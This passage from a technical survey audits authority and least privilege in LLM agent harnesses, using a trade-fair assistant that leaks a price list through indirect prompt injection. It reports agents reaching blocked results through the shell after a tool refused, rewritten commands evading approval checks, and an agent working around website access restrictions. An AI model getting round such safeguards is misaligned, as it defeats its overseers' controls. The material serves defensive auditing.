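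The design has gaps that none of these tests would reveal. ScopeGate checks only the arguments that have a list of approved values. The trade-fair company could list approved addresses for `send_email` but not approved message bodies, so M could still send confidential text to an approved address that should not receive it. ScopeGate also checks each call separately, whereas a system such as SEAgent compares several. The approved values have to stay fixed for a whole conversation, which protects them from the model but means they can become outdated before it ends. Zhou and Zhang point out that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent.

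### One credential for many tasks

A per-call check also requires knowing whose task the call belongs to, and the credential often does not show this. A support agent typically holds one company key that works for every customer. The payment service receives the same key whether the agent is answering Alice's complaint or Bob's, so it cannot detect when something in Alice's e-mail leads to a refund on Bob's account. The agent has ambient authority, as Hardy's compiler did. A restricted key limits the kinds of operation the agent can perform but does not tie them to a customer, and the scopes in MCP's authorization standard are similarly coarse.

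On a developer's own computer, the shared credential is the user account. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and reported thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ran the same model, so differences in behaviour came from the surrounding software or from chance. Under each of them, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, where programs often keep API keys. When asked to read such a secret, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and the one in Claude Code in four out of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret every time before printing it, but the masking came from the model, and Gemini CLI itself would have let the secret through.

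Some designs keep credentials away from the agent. In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description, so the agent has no credential that it could use for anything else.

### Tools that contain other tools

Removing a tool from an agent restricts it only if the remaining tools can't do the same things. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined thirteen open-source coding agents, which had between zero and 37 tools each. Every agent that let the model choose its own actions could read, search, edit and execute. One of them, mini-swe-agent, does all of this with a single tool that runs shell commands. Removing the file editor from an agent that also has a shell mostly makes editing less convenient.

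Two of the thirteen agents offer different tools at different stages. AutoCodeRover gives its search stage eight tools that can only search or read, and gives the stage that writes the patch no tools. Prometheus limits one step to reading files and limits the step that verifies bug fixes to `run_command`. A command can also edit files, so the second limit is less narrow than it looks in a list of tools. The damage a command can do depends on the container in which Prometheus runs it.

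Li and colleagues tested the same weakness directly by having agents try to write a file outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work. Gemini CLI's file tool refused, even in the "bypass" mode that skips approval prompts. A shell command in that mode reached the same location under all three programs. When a real model was in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 57%, but the experiment with scripted commands shows that the shell allows the write regardless of how the model behaves.

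Network access had the same problem. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but shell commands bypass this check. With the model in control, Codex CLI's agent reached an internal host in five runs, Gemini CLI's in one and Claude Code's in none. Li and colleagues suspect that the system prompts and the choice of tools explain the difference, but did not test them separately.

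An agent can bypass access restrictions even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form and worked around access restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact.

An agent's permissions can also change while it works. In bypass mode, all three programs Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do this in the mode that automatically approves only edits. The experiment did not establish whether the programs would apply the new settings. Rombaut notes that Codex CLI has a tool, `request_permissions`, that lets the model request wider access during a session. A list of permissions made at the start of a session may therefore be out of date by the end.

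### A planning mode that keeps the shell

Many coding agents have a mode for planning changes without making them. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured what such modes prevent. They drew up 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials. For each one they looked for the smallest groups of participants who could bring it about, where a participant might be the user, the agent or a model that reviews the agent's requests. A configuration's score is

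$$v = \frac{\text{outcomes that at least one group can bring about}}{599}$$

The open-source agent OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode. In Plan mode the main agent loses the ordinary file-editing tool, with a few exceptions for the plan itself, but it keeps the shell and can start a subagent that is allowed to edit. Chen and colleagues found that both modes could bring about the same 537 outcomes, which gives $v = 0.896$ for each mode, and that no outcome in either mode required the user's participation. Plan mode therefore removes a permission without reducing the agent's measured authority. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority usually needs two parties, like Alice and Bob with the password file, but here it applies to a single agent with two tools.

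Gemini CLI's planning mode is also called Plan, but it removes the shell. It can bring about only 76 of the outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode. Someone who read only the names of the modes, or checked only whether the editing tool was missing, would probably think the two products were equally restricted.

In Codex, the permission setting mainly changes whether the user has to take part. In Full Access mode, the agent can reach 599 outcomes, only two more than in the mode that asks for approval. However, 279 of the outcomes in the asking mode require the user's agreement, while in Full Access the agent can bring about all 599 alone. The approval requirement may provide limited protection, since people accept most of the permission prompts they see.

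Some approval steps can be bypassed. OpenCode asks the user before running a recognised command that would delete a file outside the project. The check works on the text of the command, and Chen and colleagues found that an equivalent command, written differently, could avoid it. Codex had a similar gap in its command check, but its sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace. The sandbox is stronger because it limits what any running command can reach, however the command is written.

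These figures apply to specific versions and to a list of outcomes that the researchers chose, and they count trivial and disastrous outcomes equally. They measure which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur. A route that the researchers overlooked could only raise a score, so 76 is a lower bound for Gemini's planning mode.

### What a subagent inherits

When an agent starts a subagent, the harness has to decide what the new agent may do. Barbaste and colleagues found little agreement on this. Nine of their eleven systems can run subagents, one of them, Pi, only through an extension. For Claude Code they relied on a source snapshot in circulation, while the code of most of the others is public. The rules in seven of the nine were as follows in July 2026:

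| Agent | What a subagent may use | Subagents of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | for workers under a coordinator, 16 listed tools, including the shell | allowed |
| Codex CLI | the parent's sandbox and command rules, with tools filtered by role | allowed, and the program tracks the depth |
| Gemini CLI | the tools in the subagent's own definition | not among local agents |
| Mistral Vibe | only a profile for exploring code | not allowed |
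| Hermes | tools that the parent also has, minus six | not allowed by default |
| OpenCode | the tools in its own definition, minus what the parent's rules deny | off by default, without a numeric limit if switched on |
| Pi | the tools in its own definition | no limit |

Hermes and OpenCode differ in a way that affects attenuation. Let $R$ be the tools that a subagent's definition requests, $B$ the six tools that Hermes always withholds and $D$ the tools that the parent's rules deny. With $P$ for direct permissions, as before, the two rules are roughly

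$$P_{\text{Hermes}}(\text{child}) = (R \cap P(\text{parent})) \setminus B, \qquad P_{\text{OpenCode}}(\text{child}) = R \setminus D$$

Under the first rule, a subagent can never have a tool that its parent lacks. The second rule doesn't guarantee this, because a parent can lack a permission that no rule explicitly denies. For example, OpenCode's main agents must ask the user before their file-reading tool opens a `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Chen and colleagues found that its Explore subagent may read the file without asking. The subagent doesn't inherit the requirement to ask because that requirement isn't a denial.

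Even some denials don't carry over to subagents. Plan mode denies ordinary editing, yet Chen and colleagues found that an agent in Plan mode can start a Build subagent that edits files. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that passes denials down. Perhaps OpenCode passes on the denials set for a session but not those built into a mode, or perhaps the code changed between July and August, when the two groups obtained their copies. An auditor would do better to start a subagent and test what it can do than to trust either description.

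The Hermes rule covers only tools. A Hermes subagent also gets its parent's provider settings and credentials, so an intersection of tool lists does not show everything the subagent receives.

Claude Code also has permission modes, which can matter more than a subagent's definition. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a subagent inherits its parent's mode. It can sometimes have a different one, but not if the parent is skipping permission checks, accepting edits automatically or running in auto mode. A developer may therefore define a cautious subagent that runs without checks because the session is in bypass mode. Li and colleagues saw inheritance in all three of their programs. Across three permission modes and 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

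Giving a subagent an exact copy of its parent's permissions does not expand what the system can do, and Chen and colleagues' score does not change when Codex starts more agents. But the copy does remove steps at which an attack might fail. In the trade-fair example, R had no access to files, so the page's author needed O to act on R's report. If R had been a subagent with all of O's permissions, the page's author would have needed to influence only R to get the price list opened.

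Depth limits do little about this. They cap how long a chain of agents can grow, which helps control cost and keep track of what is running. But OpenCode's Plan agent regains its editing tool with a single level of delegation, and the trade-fair attack also needs no more than one. Delegation can also erase the record of who wrote an instruction, because a subagent's report may reach the parent without a reliable mark of where each part came from.

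### Memory shared between tasks

Coding agents increasingly keep notes from one session to the next. By Bishop and Snyder's post rule, these notes connect otherwise unrelated tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments with three programs, text that an agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the start of the next session in all three. A note in the user's own memory file appeared in every project. An agent that reads web pages on Monday can thus influence one that handles confidential files on Friday, even if neither calls the other.

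How much this matters depends on who may write to the memory and whether anyone reviews what they write. Barbaste and colleagues describe several arrangements. Codex CLI extracts notes from past sessions in the background, and a subagent without network access merges them into the stored files. Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, checks what goes into them for signs of prompt injection and does not let subagents write to them. In Gemini CLI, a subagent searches finished sessions for reusable skills and puts its proposals in an inbox for the user's approval.

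That inbox is the only human review step of its kind among the eleven systems, but it covers only one of the two routes to Gemini CLI's memory. The main agent can also change its memory files directly with the ordinary editing tools. When Rombaut studied Gemini CLI for a paper published in April 2026, it had a separate tool for saving memories, but Google had removed that tool by July. An auditor who looked for a memory tool in the July version would have found none, although the agent could still write to its memory.

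Deleting a bad note may not get rid of it. Li and colleagues deleted a memory file and found its text still in the transcript of the session that had loaded it. All three programs load the saved transcript when a user resumes a session, and none checks who wrote the entries.

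## Building the audit graph from code, configuration and tool descriptions

The audit graph for three agents is easy to draw by hand. Real agent programs are harder to graph because their agents and tools are spread over many files, and many of the links come from framework conventions that the reader has to know. Researchers have therefore written static analysis tools that produce the graph from source code. Besides code, *Agents as Software* (2026) lists prompts, tool schemas, policies, memory settings and workflow structure as things to check before an agent runs. In its example, an agent has instructions in its prompt to issue refunds but no tool that can show whether the customer has returned the item.

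### Links that are not function calls

A call graph has an edge from one function to another if the first function's code calls the second. In an agent program, a call graph misses most of the important links. A developer gives an agent a tool by writing something like `tools=[web_search]`, which puts the function in a list. The developer's own code never calls `web_search`. The framework calls it later if the model's output includes a request for it by name.

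*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a short program in the style of another framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK. ResearchAgent can search the web, and OpsAgent can send e-mail through an MCP server. The user asks for recent updates on a subject and wants a certain person notified. A handoff declaration lets ResearchAgent pass the job to OpsAgent, and a shared session stores the conversation in a database that both agents use. Neither is a function call between the agents, so a call graph would show them as unconnected.

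The handoff declaration also shows little about how much information passes along the link. According to OpenAI's documentation, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer supplies an input filter. OpsAgent would therefore read the search results themselves, including any instructions planted in them, even if ResearchAgent had left those instructions out of its summary.

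### How AgentFlow builds its graph

AgentFlow, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies. The tool nodes include MCP servers and packaged skills. A control policy is anything that can block or redirect an action, such as a permission check or a request for human approval. AgentFlow connects these nodes in three graphs:

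- **The component graph** records what belongs together. It links each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, each policy to the agent or tool it governs, and agents to the other agents they work with. Its edges have no direction.
- **The control-flow graph** has an arrow from an agent to every tool or agent that it can start.
- **The data-flow graph** shows where information can go. Its arrows run from prompts to agents, from agents to tools and back, from one agent to another, and to and from memory.

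An approval rule becomes a node in the middle of a control-flow edge. Let $A$ be the set of agents, $G$ the control policies and $C$ the tools. AgentFlow first collects the possible transitions as triples

$$T \subseteq A \times (G \cup \{\bot\}) \times (A \cup C)$$

where $\bot$ means that no policy applies. A triple $(a, \bot, t)$ produces the edge $a \to t$. A triple $(a, g, t)$ produces $a \to g$ and $g \to t$, so the only way to the target leads through the policy.

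To get from code to these graphs, AgentFlow first looks for constructs it knows, such as an agent constructor or a handoff declaration, and translates them into facts with the same form for every framework. This requires working out what each name refers to. OpsAgent's tool list contains only the name `send_email`, and AgentFlow has to follow it back to the place where the developer defined it as an MCP tool that always needs approval. AgentFlow then adds the links within each agent and finally the links between agents. For the example program, the main results are:

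| In the code | In the graph |
|---|---|
| `tools=[web_search]` | ResearchAgent → `web_search`, with data going out as arguments and coming back as results |
| `handoff(agent=ops_agent)` | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent, for both control and data |
| `require_approval: always` | OpsAgent → approval → `send_email` |
| `session=session` | data passing between the agents and the stored conversation |

If one agent writes to a memory and another reads it, the data-flow graph extracted from the code contains a path from the first agent to the second through the memory, as in Bishop and Snyder's post rule.

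Wang and colleagues had to write translation rules for each framework separately. The rules cover 143 constructs: 48 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, 31 in Semantic Kernel, 27 in LangChain and LangGraph, 22 in LlamaIndex and 15 in CrewAI. Some constructs, such as LangGraph's `Command(update=..., goto=...)`, have two effects. `Command` changes the shared data and names the next step, so it adds to both the data-flow and the control-flow graph.

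Code analysis cannot predict whether the model will search the web or hand the job over, so AgentFlow includes every transition the program allows. Its graph therefore gives a permission-based bound in Miller's sense.

### Prompt-to-tool paths in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and searched the projects' graphs for what they call prompt-to-tool risks. A risk is a triple $(p, a, c)$ of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool, where data can flow from $p$ to $a$ (possibly through several other agents), control can pass from $a$ to $c$, and $a$ can supply $c$'s arguments.

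AgentFlow found at least one such path in 238 programs, or 4.4%, and 4,357 paths in total. In 129 of these programs, a tool at the end of a path could send data out. In 74 it could access files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some programs are in more than one group. The share of programs with a risk ranged from 1% for CrewAI to 18% for LlamaIndex. The differences may reflect what people build with each framework, or how well AgentFlow can analyze it.

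Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports against the source code and judged 73 to be correct. Of the 27 they rejected, 25 did contain a real path from prompt to tool, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed. Thirteen involved file access without writing or deleting, seven read-only database queries and five restricted calculators. An auditor looking for authority leaks might want to keep many of these. The trade-fair attack, for example, needs a tool that reads a file but not one that writes or deletes files.

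AgentFlow also missed a risk in nine of 100 examined agents that had powerful tools but no report. Typical causes were tools attached at runtime and custom wrappers around commands. If most agents with powerful tools go unreported, the agents with missed risks could outnumber the correct reports, so this result does not mean that AgentFlow finds 91% of all risks.

The search counts a route even if it passes through an approval step. A report about OpsAgent and `send_email` would therefore look the same with or without the approval rule, and the auditor has to check the graph for the guard. The search also starts from prompts and instructions, but in indirect prompt injection the attacker's text arrives as a tool result, so an auditor would have to add tool results to the starting points. The data-flow graph already contains the edges needed for this.

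Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two simpler tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, which mostly read the explicit structure of the code. On a sample of 60 programs from three frameworks, the results were:

| Tool | Programs analysed | Agents | Tools | Data-flow edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 35 | none |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 54 | none |
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 314 | 1,222 |

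These figures include anything a tool reported wrongly, so they measure how much more AgentFlow reports but not how accurate its graphs are. The missing data-flow edges are the more serious difference, because without them a graph cannot show that content from a web page reaches an agent that sends e-mail.

Other static tools look for different problems. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), AgentProof checks workflow structure, Agent Audit combines data-flow analysis with searches for exposed credentials and excessive privileges, and AgentRaft builds call graphs across tools to find data that an agent discloses unnecessarily.

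### Bills of materials

Many companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of a program's packages and their versions. They use it, for example, to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Several groups have proposed extending the list to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that adds model weights, prompts, initial memory contents and connected MCP servers. The version in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) covers MCP servers in more detail, listing each tool's name, description and parameters, whether the tool acts as a source or a sink, and where validation or approval takes place.

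For a leak audit, the connections between components matter more than the list of components. An inventory of the trade-fair assistant would contain three agents and three tools, and it would be the same if R held all the tools and O and M held none. Wang and colleagues ran three existing inventory tools and AgentFlow on 100 programs. Trusera's tool produced the most entries, 3,615, but identified no agents and no links between components. Cisco's tool linked some agents to their models but linked none to tools. AgentFlow recovered 403 links between agents and tools, along with links to prompts, models, memory and other agents.

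An inventory that links components can still list tools an agent cannot call. AgentFlow's formula for a bill of materials gives each agent everything it can reach in the component graph, whose edges have no direction. Taken literally, the formula puts `web_search` on OpsAgent's list because OpsAgent connects to ResearchAgent, even though OpsAgent cannot call that tool. The control-flow graph is the one to use for permissions.

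### Keeping evidence apart from the verdict

AgentFlow's 27 rejected reports show how hard it is to judge whether a path is dangerous. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) avoids this difficulty by not automating the judgment. Its tool, AgentSecGraph, starts from sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and collects information about each one from the surrounding code.

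Cui's example has three agent tools that all run a command. In the first, an argument from the agent goes straight into the command. In the second, the code overwrites that argument with a constant, so the agent has no influence on the command. In the third, the argument reaches the command only if it is on a list of allowed values. A scanner that searches for dangerous operations would report all three alike.

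For each operation $o$, AgentSecGraph fills in a record

$$C(o) = \langle R, S, D, T, P, G, E \rangle$$

Here $R$ is the operation's connection to an agent, $S$ the source of its input and $D$ the evidence that the input reaches it. $T$ is any boundary the input crosses between less and more trusted parts, $P$ the privileges the code reveals, $G$ any apparent safeguards and $E$ the kind of outside effect. Many edges in the resulting graph have names such as `may_guard` and `may_data_depend_on`, because the code is evidence of these relationships but doesn't prove them.

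Cui distinguishes between sensitive operations, behaviours and vulnerabilities. Identifying a behaviour also requires evidence about the operation's inputs and context. Whether there is a vulnerability depends on facts that are often missing from the source code, such as who can reach the agent, which account it runs under and whether its safeguards work. The presence of a safeguard in the code is weak evidence that it works, as the NaN bug in Mellafe Zuvic's prototype showed.

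Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 repositories containing 37,542 source files, which took about 51 minutes on a laptop. It found 23,866 sensitive operations. There was evidence that an outside input reached 41% of them, and 13% had possible safeguards around them. Both percentages depend heavily on the kind of operation. AgentSecGraph traced inputs to 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools, which are among the most important edges in an audit graph. It follows values mainly within a small area of code, and it analyzes TypeScript and JavaScript less well than Python.

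Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 of the repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. Safeguards or limits on their use kept the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities. Cui did not choose the cases at random, so one in 22 is not an estimate of how often such behaviours are dangerous. The result supports keeping evidence separate from verdicts, since a tool that reported every path as a vulnerability would have been wrong about most of these cases.

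A further experiment, on nine cases, is less informative because it compared the full record with a view that contained only the operation. Cui scored five kinds of context, and that view can preserve only one of them. It preserved 20% of the relevant context, compared with 91% for the full record. The full record lost points in the four cases without a safeguard, because AgentSecGraph cannot record that a safeguard is absent. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the record whether an operation is unprotected or the analysis failed to find its protection.

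### The graph for O, R and M

The trade-fair company's developers would probably build O as a manager that calls R and M as if they were tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this design when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. A good static analysis of the program should recover the following:

| Part of the graph | Contents |
|---|---|
| Nodes | the agents O, R and M, with their instructions and models; the employee's request; `read_files`, `fetch_web` and `send_email` |
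| Component edges | each agent with its instructions, its model and its tool; O with R; O with M |
| Control-flow edges | O → `read_files`; R → `fetch_web`; M → `send_email`; O → R; O → M |
| Data-flow edges | the request → O; each agent's instructions → that agent; each agent → its tool, and back; O → R, and back; O → M, and back |

The graph has no memory nodes or control policies, because the company has not set up either. Without control policies, no step between the web page and the outgoing e-mail requires approval.

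Two paths in the data-flow graph together make up the leak. The page's text can travel from `fetch_web` through R, O and M to `send_email`, and the price list can travel from `read_files` through O and M to the same tool. The first path is missing from the control-flow graph because R influences O only through its reply.

If the auditor marks `send_email` as sensitive, AgentFlow's search for prompt-to-tool risks will report that the employee's request can reach it, which is how the assistant is meant to work. The search will report that the page's text can reach it only if the auditor adds the results of `fetch_web` to the starting points. AgentSecGraph would produce a separate graph for each sensitive operation. The graph for sending e-mail could show whether the code checks the address, but not that the address might come from a web page R had read.

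The page's author, W, and the recipient of the e-mail are outside the program, so the auditor has to add them. Tool labels can help, since an MCP server can use `openWorldHint` to mark a tool that deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) advises treating anything from outside as possibly untrusted. By default, unlabeled tools count as open to the outside and able to make destructive changes.

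A shared notes folder, like the one that could reconnect R to O, is harder to recover because the tools that write and read it share only a file path inside their code, and AgentFlow works mainly with what the framework declares. Wang and colleagues suggest combining AgentFlow with conventional program analysis to examine a tool's internals. A simpler precaution is to list the files, databases and mailboxes that each tool can read or write, and add an edge wherever one tool can read what another writes.

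### Tools and credentials that appear at run time

In Wang and colleagues' example, `send_email` is really the label of an MCP server, and the code gives only the server's address. According to OpenAI's guide, its service requests the list of tools from a remote server when the model selects that server. With this kind of hosted tool, the model can then run any tool the server offers without a callback to the developer's program. If the server also had a tool for reading the mailbox, the program's source code would be the same.

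The list can also change. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), an accepted amendment to MCP, requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh. The stated time is an estimate, and the server may change its tools sooner. Lists may also differ between users, so an auditor should request the list with the account the agent will use.

Configuration files help but can be wrong or incomplete. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an MCP server for the business software ServiceNow whose configuration file lists 93 tools. Eleven of them have no code behind them, and the server adds one that is not in the file, so agents can actually use 83. An audit can also overlook a configuration file. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that programs such as Claude Code and Cursor keep a list of MCP servers in the user's profile, but many also read a second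 list from the project folder. The detector it evaluates reads only the profile, so it misses every server that a project adds.

Credentials are usually missing from the code because developers should not store keys there. The trade-fair company's code might show that M gets a mail key from an environment variable, but not whether the key works for one mailbox or for everybody's. AgentSecGraph found no explicit evidence of privileges for any of its 23,866 operations, and it does not infer what account a program will run under. An auditor therefore has to look up each key's rights with the service that issued it.

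### Tools that change after approval

*ETDI* (2025) describes an attack called a rug pull, in which a provider offers a harmless tool, waits until users have approved it and then alters it. In its example, a wallpaper program keeps its name and version number but begins searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading what it finds. Clients typically don't fetch and check the full definition again before each call, so nothing prompts users to reconsider their approval.

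Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly entries in the official MCP registry change. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% got a new description. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers already in the registry, and could not catch changes to new ones. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) and periodically checking the whole registry. These figures cover only the short summaries in the registry. The tool descriptions that a model reads come from the servers themselves and may change at a different rate.

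A hash of a tool's definition does not reveal a change in what the tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test requests to 59 tools on real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses, although the researchers had fixed the version numbers. Their method catches such changes by comparing a tool's current responses with those it gave at approval. It can't catch a tool that gives the same answers while secretly copying the data it receives.

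### What a tool really does

Tool descriptions can be wrong from the start. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, they collected its main function and the helper functions it uses, then asked a language model both whether the description matched the code and whether it failed to match. If the answers conflicted, the model weighed its explanations for both answers and decided.

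Out of 19,200 tools, 1,907 (9.9%) had a description that did not match, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. People checked 200 of the reported mismatches and found eight errors. They also checked 200 tools that had passed and found five mismatches. If that rate holds for all the tools that passed, the method missed nearly 400 more.

In the most common mismatch, the description included capabilities that the code didn't have. This adds a false edge to the audit graph, which wastes the auditor's time but hides nothing. Undeclared effects, about a quarter of the mismatches, are worse because they leave a real edge out. In one illustration, a weather tool also saves the city to the user's history, updates a profile and sends the query to an analytics service. An auditor who relied on the description would record the tool as one that only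 retrieves information.

Shi and colleagues could make this comparison because they had the code. A company that connects to someone else's server usually has only the tool's description and labels such as `readOnlyHint`, which is supposed to mean that the tool changes nothing. According to the Model Context Protocol, a server can set this label and still delete the user's files, so clients should treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. Even if the label is accurate, a remote tool still receives whatever the model puts in its arguments. It is safest to draw a remote tool as both a source and a sink, because its results may contain instructions and its operator may keep anything the agent sends.

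## Finding permissions that are granted but not needed

The simplest use of an audit graph is to look for permissions that could go. Let $P$ be the set of permissions a program holds and $N$ the set it needs to do its job. The audit computes the excess

$$E = P \setminus N$$

and the owner removes whatever is in it. Configuration usually gives $P$, but hardly anyone writes down $N$, so auditors have to estimate it. They can examine the code to find every permission the program could ever use, $C$, or examine logs to find the permissions it has used so far, $U$. A program that does only what it should, and perhaps contains some code that never runs, has $U \subseteq N \subseteq C$. It follows that

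$$P \setminus C \;\subseteq\; E \;\subseteq\; P \setminus U$$

Even with perfect analysis, a code audit may miss some unneeded permissions, and a log audit may flag some that the program needs.

### Stowaway and the Android permission map

In 2011, Android apps had to declare their permissions before installation, and users could only accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) investigated whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. They built Stowaway, a tool that finds the protected operations in an app's compiled code, looks up the permission each one requires, and compares those permissions with the ones the app requests.

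Building the lookup table was the hard part because the checks for Android 2.2's 134 permissions were scattered through the system's code. The documentation gave requirements for only 78 methods of the API, the set of operations that Android offers to apps. Felt and colleagues modified Android to log every permission check, then called as many API methods as they could. An automatic test generator covered 60% of the 16,732 methods. With a second generator, whose tests they could edit by hand, they reached 85%. They then ran tests with and without each permission to confirm that a call failed only when the permission was missing.

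"Android Permissions Demystified" found permission checks on 1,259 API calls, sixteen times as many as the 78 listed in the documentation. Six of those 78 entries did not match Android's behavior. One named a permission that did not exist, and five of the apps in the paper's later scan requested it.

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps from the Android Market, most of them popular and free. They first checked the results for 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had issued 42 warnings about 18 of these apps, and three of the warnings (7%) were wrong. It flagged 323 of the other 900 apps (about 36%) as over-privileged, meaning that they held more permissions than they needed. Among the flagged apps whose code Stowaway could follow completely, 56% had one unneeded permission and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers did not measure how many unneeded permissions Stowaway missed.

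All three false warnings involved permissions needed outside the API calls that Stowaway had mapped. Two apps ran a shell command that required a permission, and one displayed a web page that requested the user's location. Stowaway also had trouble with reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose a method by name while it runs. In 105 apps, it could not identify the target of at least one such call. It flagged 53% of these apps, compared with 33% of the rest, and Felt and colleagues suspected a mixture of false alarms and real mistakes. Agent frameworks also look up tools by name at run time, so static analysis of agents faces much the same difficulty.

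Many of the extra permissions came from confusion. `ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE` and `ACCESS_WIFI_STATE` sound alike, and developers often requested both when they needed one. Some used a class's methods for reading settings but requested the permission for changing them. Others copied wrong advice from message boards or left in a permission needed only for testing. Developers also had an incentive to request permissions early, because an update that required more permissions would not install automatically, though Felt and colleagues could not tell how many requested extra permissions for this reason.

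One kind of mistake shows the limits of the method. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own Camera app to take the picture. The Camera app needs the permission and the app that calls it does not. Removing the permission is correct, but the app can still get a picture taken, so its authority has hardly changed. (When an app gets another to do something that it should not be able to cause, security researchers call this permission re-delegation.)

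### Granted and used permissions in the cloud

Cloud providers log how their customers' employees and programs use permissions, and can use these logs to estimate which permissions are needed. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a service that compares the permissions a principal holds with those it has used in the last 90 days. The service may then suggest revoking a role or replacing it with a narrower one. *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a similar tool that reports roles, passwords, keys and individual permissions unused for a period the customer specifies. AWS's Security Hub fixes this period at 90 days.

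Unused permissions tend to accumulate. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) calls them dormant permissions and attributes them to administrators who give a whole group access to everything any member uses and rarely narrow the policy later.

But a permission can be unused and still necessary. Suppose a program closes the company's accounts once a year. On about three days out of four, a 90-day log will contain no trace of it. Other needs arise at random, such as restoring a database after a failure. If a need arises $\lambda$ times a year on average, independently each time, the chance that a log covering $w$ days shows no use at all is

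$$e^{-\lambda w/365}$$

A 90-day log has a 78% chance of missing a permission that is needed about once a year at irregular times. In most cases, AWS keeps records for at least 400 days of which services a principal has used. A 400-day record would always catch the annual accounts, but would still have a 33% chance of missing the database repair.

The providers deal with this partly by leaving some unused permissions in place. Google trains a model on which permissions people tend to use together. If most people who use permissions A and B also use C, someone who has recently used only A and B may keep C. Google also requires a person to review each recommendation before it takes effect. AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* leaves administrators to balance access against least privilege. AWS can also generate a policy from a user's recent activity, but *Secure IAM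 on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that this policy may be too strict and need loosening by hand.

Logs can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. The records described in AWS's *GenerateServiceLastAccessedDetails* include all attempts to call an API, so even an intruder's failed attempts can make a permission look active. An agent that follows an injected instruction creates the same problem. If the trade-fair company checked its logs after the attack, it would see that O had recently used `read_files`, and if it compared only granted and used permissions, it would keep the permission. For agents, $U$ is therefore not always a subset of $N$.

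### Checking cloud permissions against code

Logs also omit code that has not run yet. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, avoided this problem by applying Stowaway's approach to 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, traces each function's calls to AWS and looks up the permissions they require. As with Android, no complete official list of these permissions existed, so they assembled one from several kinds of documentation and software files.

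Of the applications in the sample, 376 (47.7%) had excess permissions. The median application held 9 permissions and needed 1. The averages were 683 held and 2.4 needed, mostly because of wildcards such as `s3:*`, which grants every action on AWS's file storage service. The 184 applications with wildcards held about 98% of all permissions in the sample, so the median is a better guide to what a typical developer does. The sample consists of public projects that include their own access policies, and company accounts may look different.

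Another common cause was giving every function in an application the same permissions, which happened in 699 of the applications. One program for managing tasks had five functions that each needed one database permission, but all five had the same six, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them. Giving each function only the permission it needed would reduce the total from 30 to 5. Developers can easily make the same mistake with subagents by passing one list of tools to all of them.

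Yeboah-Duako and Datta also checked whether programs still worked after losing permissions, and anyone who acts on such an audit should do the same. They chose five applications but could not deploy one. Of the 31 functions in the other four, 29 behaved as before on a local copy of AWS and 21 did on AWS itself. A function that failed both before and after losing permissions counted as unchanged. Deployment problems explain most of the difference between the two results. One function lost a permission it needed because its call went through third-party software that PrivLess could not follow.

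### What the code of MCP servers can do

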